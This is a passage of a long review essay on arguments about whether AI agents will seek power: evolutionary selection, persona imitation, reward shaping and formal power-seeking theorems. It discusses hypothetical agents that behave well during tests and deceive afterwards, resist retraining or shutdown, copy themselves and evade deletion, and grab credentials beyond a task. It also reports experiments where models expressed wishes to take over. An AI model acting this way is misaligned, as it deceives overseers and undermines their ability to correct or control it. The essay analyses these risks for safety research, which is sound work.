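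Boudry and Friederich concede that a market can produce results that nobody in it wants, but they argue that competition sometimes makes dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete for passengers, and those with bad safety records lose them. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures that came to light led to expensive legal settlements, which helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power has also become one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although early critics expected competition to erode its safety standards.

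These cases show that competition doesn't always erode safety, but they are less reassuring about AI. An airline passenger bears the risk of a crash and can easily find out about past ones. A company whose AI agent wins contracts by misleading people may profit from the deception while others are harmed, and the company may never learn why the agent does so well. Safety in aviation and nuclear power also depends on strict regulation, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, both because it has so many uses that regulators can't list all the ways it might fail and because even its developers don't understand how a trained network works.

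Boudry and Friederich deny that this ignorance makes selection blind, since breeders who knew nothing about genes still got roughly what they wanted, apart from accidents such as potatoes that turned poisonous. They add that companies will test AI systems for many uses and against many safety requirements, and that none of those tests rewards a system for wanting to dominate.

But Darwin also described unconscious selection, which falls between deliberate breeding and natural selection. People keep the animals they like best and so change the breed without planning to. Companies that keep whichever agent earns the most money would be selecting in this way. If breaking rules helps an agent earn more, they will favour agents that break rules, as in the example with 1.2 copies. Foresight will prevent this only if someone checks for rule-breaking. Human control over copying therefore protects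 well against traits that people can see and dislike, but much less well against traits that look like good performance.

### The charge of circularity

Hendrycks argues that selection against bad behaviour has a limited effect on agents that know when others are watching. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations, yet it survives, partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when they would be caught. An AI system might also behave well in tests and selfishly afterwards, much as Volkswagen's software lowered its cars' emissions during official tests. Testers would then remove the openly selfish systems and leave those that hid their selfishness.

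Boudry and Friederich reply that this reasoning is close to circular. A system that conceals its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, so concealment can't explain where the selfishness came from.

That holds only if only selection can supply the first motive. Suppose a company trains an agent to increase sales, and the agent comes to pursue sales as its goal. It works out that misleading customers would increase sales, and that the company retrains any agent it catches doing so. If the agent's goal extends beyond testing, ordinary instrumental reasoning gives it a motive to conceal its intentions by being honest during tests, then mislead customers later.

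Boudry and Friederich can't rule this out, because they leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper. Boudry has since called the argument for it "weak and speculative" in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which makes their position consistent. But the charge of circularity then depends on the case against instrumental convergence, so a reader who accepts the coffee robot's reasoning has no grounds to accept the charge.

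Their fallback argument is that if reasoning rather than selection produces the deception, the danger is real but not Darwinian. In their view, it would be Darwinian only if selfishness built up over many generations of AI systems without an effective response from developers, and they know of no good reason to expect that. This is a fair criticism of Hendrycks's explanation, but selection could still spread a trait that it didn't create. Once a few models conceal what they do, every round of testing that removes only the models that misbehave openly makes concealment more common.

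Concealment could also begin without any motive. Hendrycks mentions the green tree viper, which looks like a vine to the birds it hunts but has no plan to deceive them. Among many models, one might happen to behave well on the kinds of questions testers ask and badly on others, and it would pass the tests. The charge of circularity doesn't apply to such a model, because it isn't hiding anything on purpose.

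### Breeders and ecosystems

The argument appeared in a leading scientific journal in April 2026, when the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, a warning by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist who wrote a well-known book on evolution with John Maynard Smith. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve.

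Müller and colleagues distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment without human control. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Both kinds of evolution already exist in computers. In Tierra, a simulated world, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody assigns the programs tasks, and the simulation has produced parasites, deception and arms races, though the programs can't leave it.

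The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves agents that write code. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on programming problems. Agents that get better at writing code can also get better at improving themselves. Müller and colleagues think such techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the programming tests that determine which agents have offspring.

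His essay quotes and answers their objections to the comparison with domestic animals. One is that farmers select for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether they can control the animal. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and greater cognitive ability is what gives people control over animals. Boudry again points to chess programs, which became far stronger without becoming harder to control. But the objection concerns general ability, which can help a system escape control as well as do the tasks people set.

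Müller and colleagues also argue that nobody is in overall charge of the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if its developer selected for docility, a social media platform may then select for engagement, and a criminal for skill at evading filters. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, who selected for many different traits according to their tastes. He adds that a harmful product people chose for their own purposes, like an addictive cigarette, is still the result of human intentions.

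He is right about where the blame lies, but that matters less for predicting what AI systems will do. If a criminal breeds agents to evade detection, the traits that help them do so would also help them if they escaped the criminal's control. Varied tastes also offer less protection if the same traits serve many different purposes. Persistence and access to resources are useful to a fraudster, a trading firm and an army.

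### How near blind selection is

All sides accept that blind selection among AI systems that copy themselves would be dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing such systems, but he thinks someone will probably release them eventually, by accident or out of malice.

Boudry also accepts that escaped systems would be hard to eliminate. Antibiotics kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, any imperfect attempt to delete self-copying AI would favour the copies that were best at avoiding deletion. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which obedient AI systems help to hunt down the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In a footnote he admits that early humans were an exception, because they drove many large animals to extinction. He thinks the comparison fails because feral AI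 would face domesticated AI of similar ability, but this assumes that the domesticated systems stay loyal.

The dispute is about how close this situation is. In July 2026, PNAS published Boudry's commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, with a response by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), *Reply to Boudry*. Müller and colleagues repeat that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because breeders can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and behavioural tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. They grant that this ability did not evolve, but think it opens the way to uncontrolled evolution.

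Blind selection requires more than the ability to copy. Copies would also have to vary in ways that their own copies inherit, and survive for many generations without people deciding which ones continue. The answer to Boudry doesn't show that this has happened, and relies instead on the precautionary principle, that a lack of certainty is no excuse for inaction when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the benefits people lose by avoiding a technology, and he blames it for opposition to nuclear power and to genetically modified rice that could have prevented blindness. A ban on releasing self-copying agents avoids most of this objection, because it would sacrifice very few benefits compared with a ban on AI.

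A week later, two researchers in New Delhi pointed out that regulators had no way to tell when a breeder scenario was turning into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking each AI system for five properties:

1. It can copy itself or start new instances without help.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
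3. It can vary, for example by rewriting itself or merging with other models.
4. Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, profit or success at avoiding detection.
5. It has access to the outside world through web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

This is more useful than asking whether a system is "Darwinian", because a regulator could check each property separately. An agent might rewrite its own instructions and remember what worked, but still depend on people to start every copy. Rana and Singh would keep it dependent by forbidding agents to acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. Despite the title, these are outright prohibitions rather than thresholds, and the proposal doesn't specify how much of each property is too much.

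Rana and Singh would also require developers of powerful agents to record the ancestry of their prompts, memories, tools and merged models. Such records could help settle the argument about nearness. Boudry says that a truly Darwinian account of deception would need deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations. He believes the opposite is happening, because companies retrain models that deceive. With these records and regular tests, researchers could check whether deceptive or honest agents leave more descendants.

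## The case that motives come from reward and from human text

Records of ancestry would show how a trait spreads among AI systems, but not how it first arose. Other researchers argue that a model's motives come from the text it learned to imitate and the behavior its training reinforced. On this view, a model trained on hermits' diaries and rewarded for tidy prose would have little motive to seek power, even if power would be useful to it. A model trained on politicians' memoirs and rewarded for winning market share might have a strong motive to seek it, even though neither model's ancestors ever fought for anything.

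### Ambition learned from text

Much of the text that language models learn to predict is about people who want things. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story that Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued before Anthropic had trained it as an assistant. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job as vice-president, not knowing that he has wanted the same job for months. David puts his own ambitions first and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what he will do to get it.

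A model can learn how ambitious people behave without competing for anything itself. People write about their desire for status, and gradient descent stores the pattern in the model's weights because it helps predict the next word. If natural selection gave people that desire, the model's power-seeking would come indirectly from human evolution.

A model can portray David without being like him, just as a novelist can write a convincing tyrant without being one. Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, call the characters a model can portray "personas". They theorize that post-training, the training after pretraining, refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and that the Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

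The most striking evidence for this theory comes from a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, writing insecure code for people who had asked for ordinary code. The model also began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who sabotages a customer's program is probably malicious in other ways too, so the training made the Assistant more like such a person. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts openly asked for insecure code, because writing it was then a sign of obedience. Instrumental convergence alone would not predict this difference, since power is equally useful to the model in both cases.

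Studies of the network's internal workings fit this explanation. In GPT-4o, researchers found a feature, or recurring pattern of activity, that they could turn up or down to strengthen or weaken this kind of misbehaviour. It is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. The training seems to have strengthened a character the model had already learned, rather than creating a new motive.

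Some of those characters are machines. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and started its private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. In the model's continuation, the goal was making paper clips. That goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would encourage it. So a model might seek power partly because people have so often written that AI would. An experiment by Tice and others, which Marks and colleagues cite, supports this. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave worse, while descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

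Imitation can also restrain a model, because most of the people it learns from do not try to seize everything they can. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence) that today's language models are not ruthless because they get nearly all their abilities from imitating humans who are not ruthless either.

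If personas matter this much, similar models could end up with very different motives. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, 60 times from the same starting point. After each answer, the model gave itself a score from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and Zhong used this score as the reward. Every run ended somewhat differently. One model became a Party loyalist, another claimed human-like feelings, and one identified itself as the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong calls this a toy project, and companies use far more specific rewards, which leave less to chance. But the runs show that reinforcement can bring out very different personas from the same model.

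### What reward does to a model

Turner, who had led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a system with rewards will not usually make it a reward optimizer, though people often assume that such a system will come to want reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over other things, for example by choosing to receive reward without eating pizza rather than eat pizza without receiving reward. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, so if those computations were about finding pizza, the agent ends up seeking pizza.

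Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, discusses another of Turner's examples, a machine that collects rubbish. Part of its network might work like a rule that makes the arm grab any rubbish near the centre of view. Each reward for collecting rubbish gives this rule more influence over the machine's behaviour. The rule need not refer to reward, and it may keep operating after the rewards stop.

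Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory. It describes an agent's values as a collection of learned patterns, called shards, each active in situations like those where it led to reward. A person might have one shard for friends and another for sweets, and their relative strength would differ between a party and a supermarket. An AI agent could likewise have one shard for pleasing its user and another for acquiring resources.

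Turner applied this reasoning to power in 2024. Suppose a company rewards an agent for completing thousands of jobs, and most of them are easier if the agent first gets a password, a bigger budget or more computing time. The agent could learn to get extra access only when a job needs it, or to get extra access whether or not a job needs it. Both rules produce the same behaviour in most jobs, so the rewards strengthen either. An agent that learned the second, simpler rule might reserve more computers than it needs. It would then be seeking power as a terminal goal, even though power earned reward only as a means of completing jobs.

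Which rule the agent learns depends partly on the mix of jobs. Suppose getting access lowers the agent's score by 1 point and is useless in 10% of jobs. An agent that always gets access then scores only 0.1 points less per job, on average, than one that gets it only when needed. If access is useless in half the jobs, the difference is 0.5 points. Training on jobs that nearly all call for more access therefore puts little pressure on an agent to learn when to do without it.

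In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his claim about reward to methods that directly adjust how likely an agent is to take each action. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's account also fits LeCun's proposed planner poorly, because the planner would search for actions that achieve a specified objective. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats wanting reward as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that leads to rewarded behaviour without unnecessary reasoning, but it argues that the same assumptions make several other motives plausible.

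There is now some direct evidence that reinforcement can change traits nobody set out to train. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes rewarding a model for solving school mathematics problems while tracking features inside its network. The direction in which training shifted a feature was associated with whether that feature initially accompanied right or wrong answers, although the size of the shift varied. If a tendency to seek extra access were associated with success in the same way, training could strengthen it too, but that is a large extrapolation from 20 rounds of training on mathematics problems. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure such training pressures and observes that qualitative arguments still dominate the debate about them.

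### How people come to want status

High status helps people get food, mates and allies, and many people also want it for its own sake. If they learned to want status itself because it kept bringing these benefits, an AI agent might learn to want power in the same way.

Byrnes strongly believes that people seek status because of innate drives as well as lifetime learning. Everybody has a learned reason to seek it, because getting one's way in a group is useful whatever one wants. Among the innate drives, he points in particular to a drive to feel liked or admired and a drive to feel feared. In *Social status part 2/2*, he compares status with the way people avoid falling off cliffs, both because they know a fall would hurt and because they have an innate fear of heights. Other behaviours have only one of these causes, such as avoiding loaded guns, which is learned, or large harmless spiders,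 which is innate.

Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) sketches how the drive to feel feared might work. Circuits deep in a person's brain detect that someone else seems to be feeling fear or submission. If the person's own body is in a state of arousal at the time, the circuits produce a feeling of reward. The response is strongest during eye contact, when the other individual is almost certainly thinking about that person. He thinks evolution favoured such a circuit because an animal whose rivals submit gets first choice of food and mates without fighting.

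This is a hypothesis about circuits that nobody has yet mapped, and Byrnes says it might be wrong. *Two notions of a goal* puts more weight on learning, arguing that people are born with very few goals, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a newborn could lack any concept of status and still have circuits that later make other people's submission rewarding. If Byrnes is right, the human desire for status is a weaker precedent for AI than it seems, because people come to love dominance after evolution made it directly rewarding, and an AI system's reward contains nothing similar unless its developers put it there.

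That supports Zador and LeCun on one point, that a drive like a chimpanzee's needs a history like a chimpanzee's. But Byrnes is far more pessimistic than they are, because evolution also gave people compassion and a wish for approval, and an agent trained purely by reinforcement would lack those as well. He expects such an agent to lie and steal whenever that served its objective. He thinks language models avoid this for now because they copy people, who have those social instincts, and that this protection will weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement. One reader replied that a system built on human imitation might keep human-like goals even as reinforcement made it better at pursuing them.

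Byrnes also questions whether advanced AI would come to value useful things for their own sake. In a discussion of *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he notes that a perfect planner would fit in with a group only when this helped it. People do better if they want to fit in, because otherwise they would often not think of it or not bother. He definitely does not expect this to apply to artificial general intelligence. His reasoning is less reassuring about present systems, which often plan badly. Like people, they could do better with a standing desire for money or access than by trying to calculate each time whether it will help.

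### Seeking power without a chance of success

Most accounts of AI takeover concern a rational agent that acts only if it has a plausible chance of winning. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) argues that imitation and reinforcement can give a model a tendency to seek power that does not depend on its chance of winning. Models may also plan badly because their abilities are uneven. They may be excellent at tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, yet poor at judging whether a particular hack would advance a larger plan. Such a model could succeed at dangerous steps even if the overall plan had no chance of working.

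Low odds of success might not deter an AI from seeking power. Suppose an agent values control of a company's network at 100, loses 10 if it fails because its developers will retrain it, and has a 1% chance of success. The attempt is worth 1 − 9.9 = −8.9, so an agent that wants control only as a means will leave the network alone. If the agent also values the access it gains along the way at 10, the attempt is worth 1.1 and it goes ahead. An agent that doesn't value access for its own sake will also go ahead if it wrongly believes its chance is 20%, because the attempt then seems to be worth 20 − 8 = 12.

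Taylor concludes that this danger will arrive before the danger from rational power-seeking, because the model needs only enough skill to do damage. As a remedy, he emphasises option control, which means limiting what a model can do instead of relying on its motives. His three scenarios can make the danger easier to imagine, but he still needs evidence that training produces a tendency strong enough to override a model's other habits.

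### Whether post-training removes the habit

Developers can answer Taylor that post-training rewards models for deferring to people, which should weaken any habit of taking more access than the user wants. The persona theory gives this answer some support. If a small change in the prompts can stop training on insecure code from making a model malicious, developers have considerable influence over the Assistant's character. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is partly an attempt to give the model a better character to imitate than the machines in science fiction.

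Boudry thinks people are breeding AI for obedience. But in his essay for Human Progress, he accepts that models learn from people who lie and manipulate, and that they may remain capable of such behaviour however hard developers try to remove it.

Yudkowsky gives a more radical reply in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (2026). He thinks that in current models, the part that talks to users and apologises for disobeying them does not control the part that writes code. He compares the talking part to Friedrich von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who seems to have sincerely wanted peace and who learned of the invasion of the Soviet Union only hours before it began. If Yudkowsky is right, a developer could make the conversation perfectly deferential without changing what the agent does during a task.

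One experiment suggests that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that the model would get an easy question about dice, and tails that it would have to help poison a city's water supply. Asked only to continue the user's words, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, it clearly favoured the result that led to the Assistant's preferred task, whereas before post-training it had usually rated the two results about equally likely. This finding may not carry over to long tasks such as running a company's servers for a week. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* examines three popular training techniques and concludes that the effect of each depends on how much of a model's behaviour its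 persona explains, which remains an open question.

A simpler reply to the developers is that the same model also earns reward for finishing jobs. Raters may mark it down for sounding domineering, while an automatic check rewards it for completing a task with a password it did not need. It could then learn to be deferential in conversation while taking more access than its tasks require, and even to explain each extra password as a way of serving the user better. According to *Power seeking agents will likely be developed*, when imitation and reinforcement favor different behavior, the outcome depends on how familiar the situation is from each kind of training and how strongly each has shaped the weights. The paper predicts that imitation will have some advantages, partly because pretraining comes first. Those advantages would be smallest in long, automated tasks unlike anything people have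 written about.

Punishing the habit might also teach a model to hide it. Marks and colleagues warn that if developers train a model to claim it doesn't know its instructions, when it does know them but isn't allowed to reveal them, the Assistant will become more like a person who is willing to lie. Training a model to deny any interest in power could have the same effect if the interest is still there.

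### Telling a habit from a plan

The clearest way to distinguish a learned desire for power from instrumental reasoning is to give an agent a task where extra power is useless. Suppose an agent has to correct one name in a directory, knows that the ordinary tool will work, and knows that the job ends there. It could also get the master credentials, but that would take an extra minute. An agent that wants access only as a means should leave the credentials alone, while one that has learned to value access for itself may take them anyway.

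It has to be clear to the agent that the access is useless. Turner predicted that agents would seek power in unfamiliar situations without any sign of a larger plan, but a prudent agent would sometimes do that too. People buy insurance without knowing what will go wrong, and an agent that faces varied jobs may reasonably keep some spare computing time. Insurance stops being a good explanation only if the agent keeps collecting resources when it knows that nothing can go wrong and when collecting them has a drawback.

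Researchers could then look for the source of the habit. If it comes from a persona, it should change when they describe the agent as a modest clerk instead of an ambitious executive while keeping its job and tools the same. If it comes from reinforcement, it should be strongest in work where extra access used to earn reward, and should fade only gradually once the rewards stop. An agent that seeks access because it has worked out that access is useful should stop as soon as it learns that access isn't useful.

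## Whether the power-seeking theorems apply to trained systems

Turner and colleagues' theorem applies to an agent that seeks access only because it has worked out that access is useful. The agent follows the best policy for its goal, and under most rearrangements of its rewards, that policy avoids shutdown. A trained model's policy is imperfect, and its goal isn't drawn at random from equally likely arrangements of rewards, since developers choose rewards for a purpose. Two later papers try to extend the theorem, one to imperfect agents and the other to agents whose goals come from training.

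### Decision-makers that can be retargeted

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent chooses the best action. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a full reward function or a single number, and produces a choice. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting leads it to the first set, a rearrangement of that setting leads it to the second.

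Their main example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. The player dies at once, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Suppose the setting assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in some order. The table shows what happens to an agent that always picks the ending with the highest value, and to a perverse agent that always picks the lowest:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Picks the highest | Picks the lowest |
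|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dies | Eats the apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dies | Eats the cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Eats the cherry | Eats the apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Eats the apple | Eats the cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Eats the cherry | Dies |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Eats the apple | Dies |

Both agents survive in four cases out of six, even though the second does as badly as possible by its own values. The general theorem covers any procedure for which n different rearrangements of a setting each turn a choice from the first set into a choice from the second, and no two rearrangements ever produce the same new setting. At least n times as many settings then lead to the second set as to the first. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2 because death's value can be swapped with that of either fruit. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that walks into the ghost whatever its setting.

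The result also depends on what the setting assigns values to. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player starts on a platform with five possible moves. Suppose that every move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If the setting assigns values to the moves themselves, at least four settings in five lead to a fatal move. If it assigns values to the places the player could end up, most settings lead down the ladder, because nearly all those places lie beyond it. The theorem therefore predicts survival only for agents that choose actions by their consequences. A habit of taking any password offered is a tendency to perform an action whatever its consequences, so the theorem gives no reason to expect such habits to favour power.

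The same game shows why ability matters. An early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no change to the rewards could make it go anywhere else. A more capable algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it stays in the first room for a key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a method is useful if it can train agents for many different tasks. In 2022 they thought agents were safe mainly because they couldn't learn the complicated behaviour needed to stop people switching them off. Agents have become far more capable since then, so this is now a weaker reason to think they are safe.

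The result doesn't require a perfect agent, but "most settings" refers to most of the settings developers could choose. Developers don't choose settings at random, so they may choose one of the minority that don't lead to power-seeking.

### Goals that fit the training

Developers choose the rewards, but their choice may not determine what the agent ends up wanting. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end were both compatible with this training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

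Krakovna and Kramar apply this to shutdown. Suppose a trained agent arrives in an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or go to one of three new places and stay there. With a discount rate of 0.9, a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, while shutdown gives its reward only once.

Suppose the agent's goal assigns 8 to shutdown and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 to the three places, and each place is worth ten times its number. Shutting down is then worth 8 and the best place is worth 7, so the agent shuts down. But the agent never encountered any of these four outcomes in training, so a goal with the numbers rearranged would fit its training equally well. If the 8 is assigned to one of the places instead, that place is worth 80 and the agent stays on. This happens in at least three in four of the possible arrangements. With n such places, the share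 is at least n/(n + 1), or 90% for nine places.

Some of the proof's assumptions concern the mathematical model, which must have finitely many states and actions, a patient agent and no negative rewards. The last condition matters because if everything else the agent could do brought negative rewards, shutting down would end them and could easily be its best choice.

The other assumptions concern training. The agent must learn a goal, and that goal must be a random draw from the set of goals compatible with its training. The new situation must also be so different that none of the situations the agent can reach from it appeared in training. An office agent that gets an unfamiliar tool still works with familiar files and people, so its training still limits which goals are compatible. The proof also doesn't cover cases where developers include shutdown among the training situations.

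The random draw is the hardest assumption to defend. In CoinRun, nobody could have predicted which of the two kinds of goal the agent would learn by counting the goals of each kind. Some researchers think training favours harmful goals more than a random draw would. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a model with harmful long-range goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would then earn high rewards, which would strengthen the harmful goals that led it to behave well. This could explain how such goals persist, but not how a model first acquires them.

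### Turner's doubts about counting

Turner has since become a sharp critic of this use of the theorems. The first paper treats the reward function as the agent's goal, which Turner now considers a serious mistake. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that make plans and judge them by some internal goal, but in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* regrets having "misdirected thousands of hours" to proving the theorems.

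In that memo, Turner criticizes a related argument about deceptive models, which holds that training will probably produce a harmful goal because many harmful goals fit the training. Turner quotes a counterexample from other critics, in which researchers trained a network to add pairs of numbers below 10,000. The network saw only 992 of the 100 million such pairs. There are 19,999 possible answers, so of all the functions that get those 992 sums right, only one in 19,999 gives the correct answer to any particular new problem. Counting functions would therefore suggest that the network would learn nothing useful, but it learned to add.

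The same objection applies to Krakovna and Kramar's random draw. Training methods make some ways of extending what a network has learned much more likely than others, and counting the alternatives doesn't account for this bias. The objection removes the reason for expecting n out of n + 1 trained agents to resist shutdown, but it doesn't show that they are safe, because the bias could make power-seeking either more or less likely.

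Turner also limits the memo to models trained mostly on text, with light refinement afterwards, and sets aside systems that people deliberately train to act on their own. Many current agents are trained to do so. Turner does worry about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects.

### What random desires make likely

Even if training did produce goals at random, most of them might not give an agent reason to seek power. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are entirely unknown to us. Any outcome is as likely to please it as any other, and learning how much it would like one outcome tells us nothing about how much it would like the rest.

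If this agent faces a single decision with two options, it has no bias towards either. For example, if the options are to seize a power station or leave it alone, an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer one as the other, however much electricity it would gain.

When there are three or more options, the agent is slightly biased toward one whose result is certain. Such an option may be very good or very bad for the agent, while an option with many possible results usually falls near the middle because it mixes good and bad. With three options, the certain one is therefore more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent chooses the three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. In a single decision, every option has at least a 25% chance of being chosen if there are three options, and at least 12.5% if there are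 four.

Gallow sees no general reason why gaining power should leave less to chance. An agent that improves its own mind, for example, can't easily predict what it will decide afterwards. A bias toward a choice also doesn't necessarily make that choice likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

The bias can be much larger when one choice leads to others. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. If it waits until the tenth day, it must take the last prize. The agent therefore has ten plans, and only one of them takes the first prize. If its desires are random, each plan is equally likely to be best, so it waits on the first day nine times in ten. For the same reason, an agent with most goals would choose the corridor with three doors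 over shutdown.

But Gallow denies that having more choices later is the same as surviving or having power. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise gives it the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if all plans are equally likely, the agent will probably start by risking its life. Getting rid of humanity might also leave an agent with fewer choices, because people keep presenting it with new decisions.

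This is a strong objection to using a count of options to measure safety from shutdown, but it also depends on the agent's desires following no pattern. An agent that likes a world with a million paper clips would presumably like one with a million and one. If its desires are patterned like this, money or computing power could help with many related goals. Gallow's percentages are therefore no better than Turner's as estimates for real systems.

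### Whether a rational agent protects its goals

Gallow finds keeping one's present goals the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent will soon choose between two prizes, and a change to its desires would make it choose the first. Keeping its desires lets it take whichever prize it now prefers, while changing them leaves it with only one possible outcome, the first prize along with new desires. If its desires for these three outcomes are drawn at random from the same distribution, it will prefer to keep its present desires two times in three. An agent with that preference would have a reason to resist retraining.

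Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent is irrational about means if it has a goal and fails to do what the goal requires. Suppose an agent makes paper clips on Monday, loses interest in them overnight and makes staples on Tuesday. It pursues its goal on Monday, and by Tuesday it no longer wants paper clips, so it never fails to pursue a goal it still has.

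This is convincing when goals fade without a decision. A person who gradually loses interest in chess has not made a mistake in reasoning. It is less convincing when the agent can foresee the change. If Omohundro's chess robot has a button that would make it prefer draughts, it knows that pressing the button will mean fewer games of chess. It still wants those games when it decides, so it has a reason not to press. That reason applies even though the effects come later, just as people have a reason to save for retirement.

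Training usually changes a model without giving it any decision to make. The danger arises when an agent learns about planned retraining and has a way to prevent it. The timing problem gives developers little protection in that case.

### When nobody can rank the options

Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence than Gallow is, and notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry. A failure to prove that power-seeking is likely is therefore only limited reassurance.

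The difficulty is that options often can't be ranked by power, which Tarsney proves by comparing two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, while each of the others has a probability of 1/6. The table shows how well two agents can do with each option, if a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0:

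| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three good outcomes, one bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one good outcome, three bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to rule out the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants to favour the one good outcome. No single sense of "power" lets us predict both choices, so we can't say which option a trained agent will take without knowing which kind of agent training produces.

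This problem mostly disappears if an agent can get near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Both agents in the table would want that. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of such power. It is much less predictive in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want. A superhuman agent with no serious rivals is therefore more worrying than an office assistant, even if their goals are equally strange.

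An agent can also have power in this sense without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza without dominating the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Similarly, animals have little reason to fight for rank unless they are competing for a resource.

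### How much power an agent would want

An agent could want some power without wanting enough to endanger humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments establish at most weaker claims.

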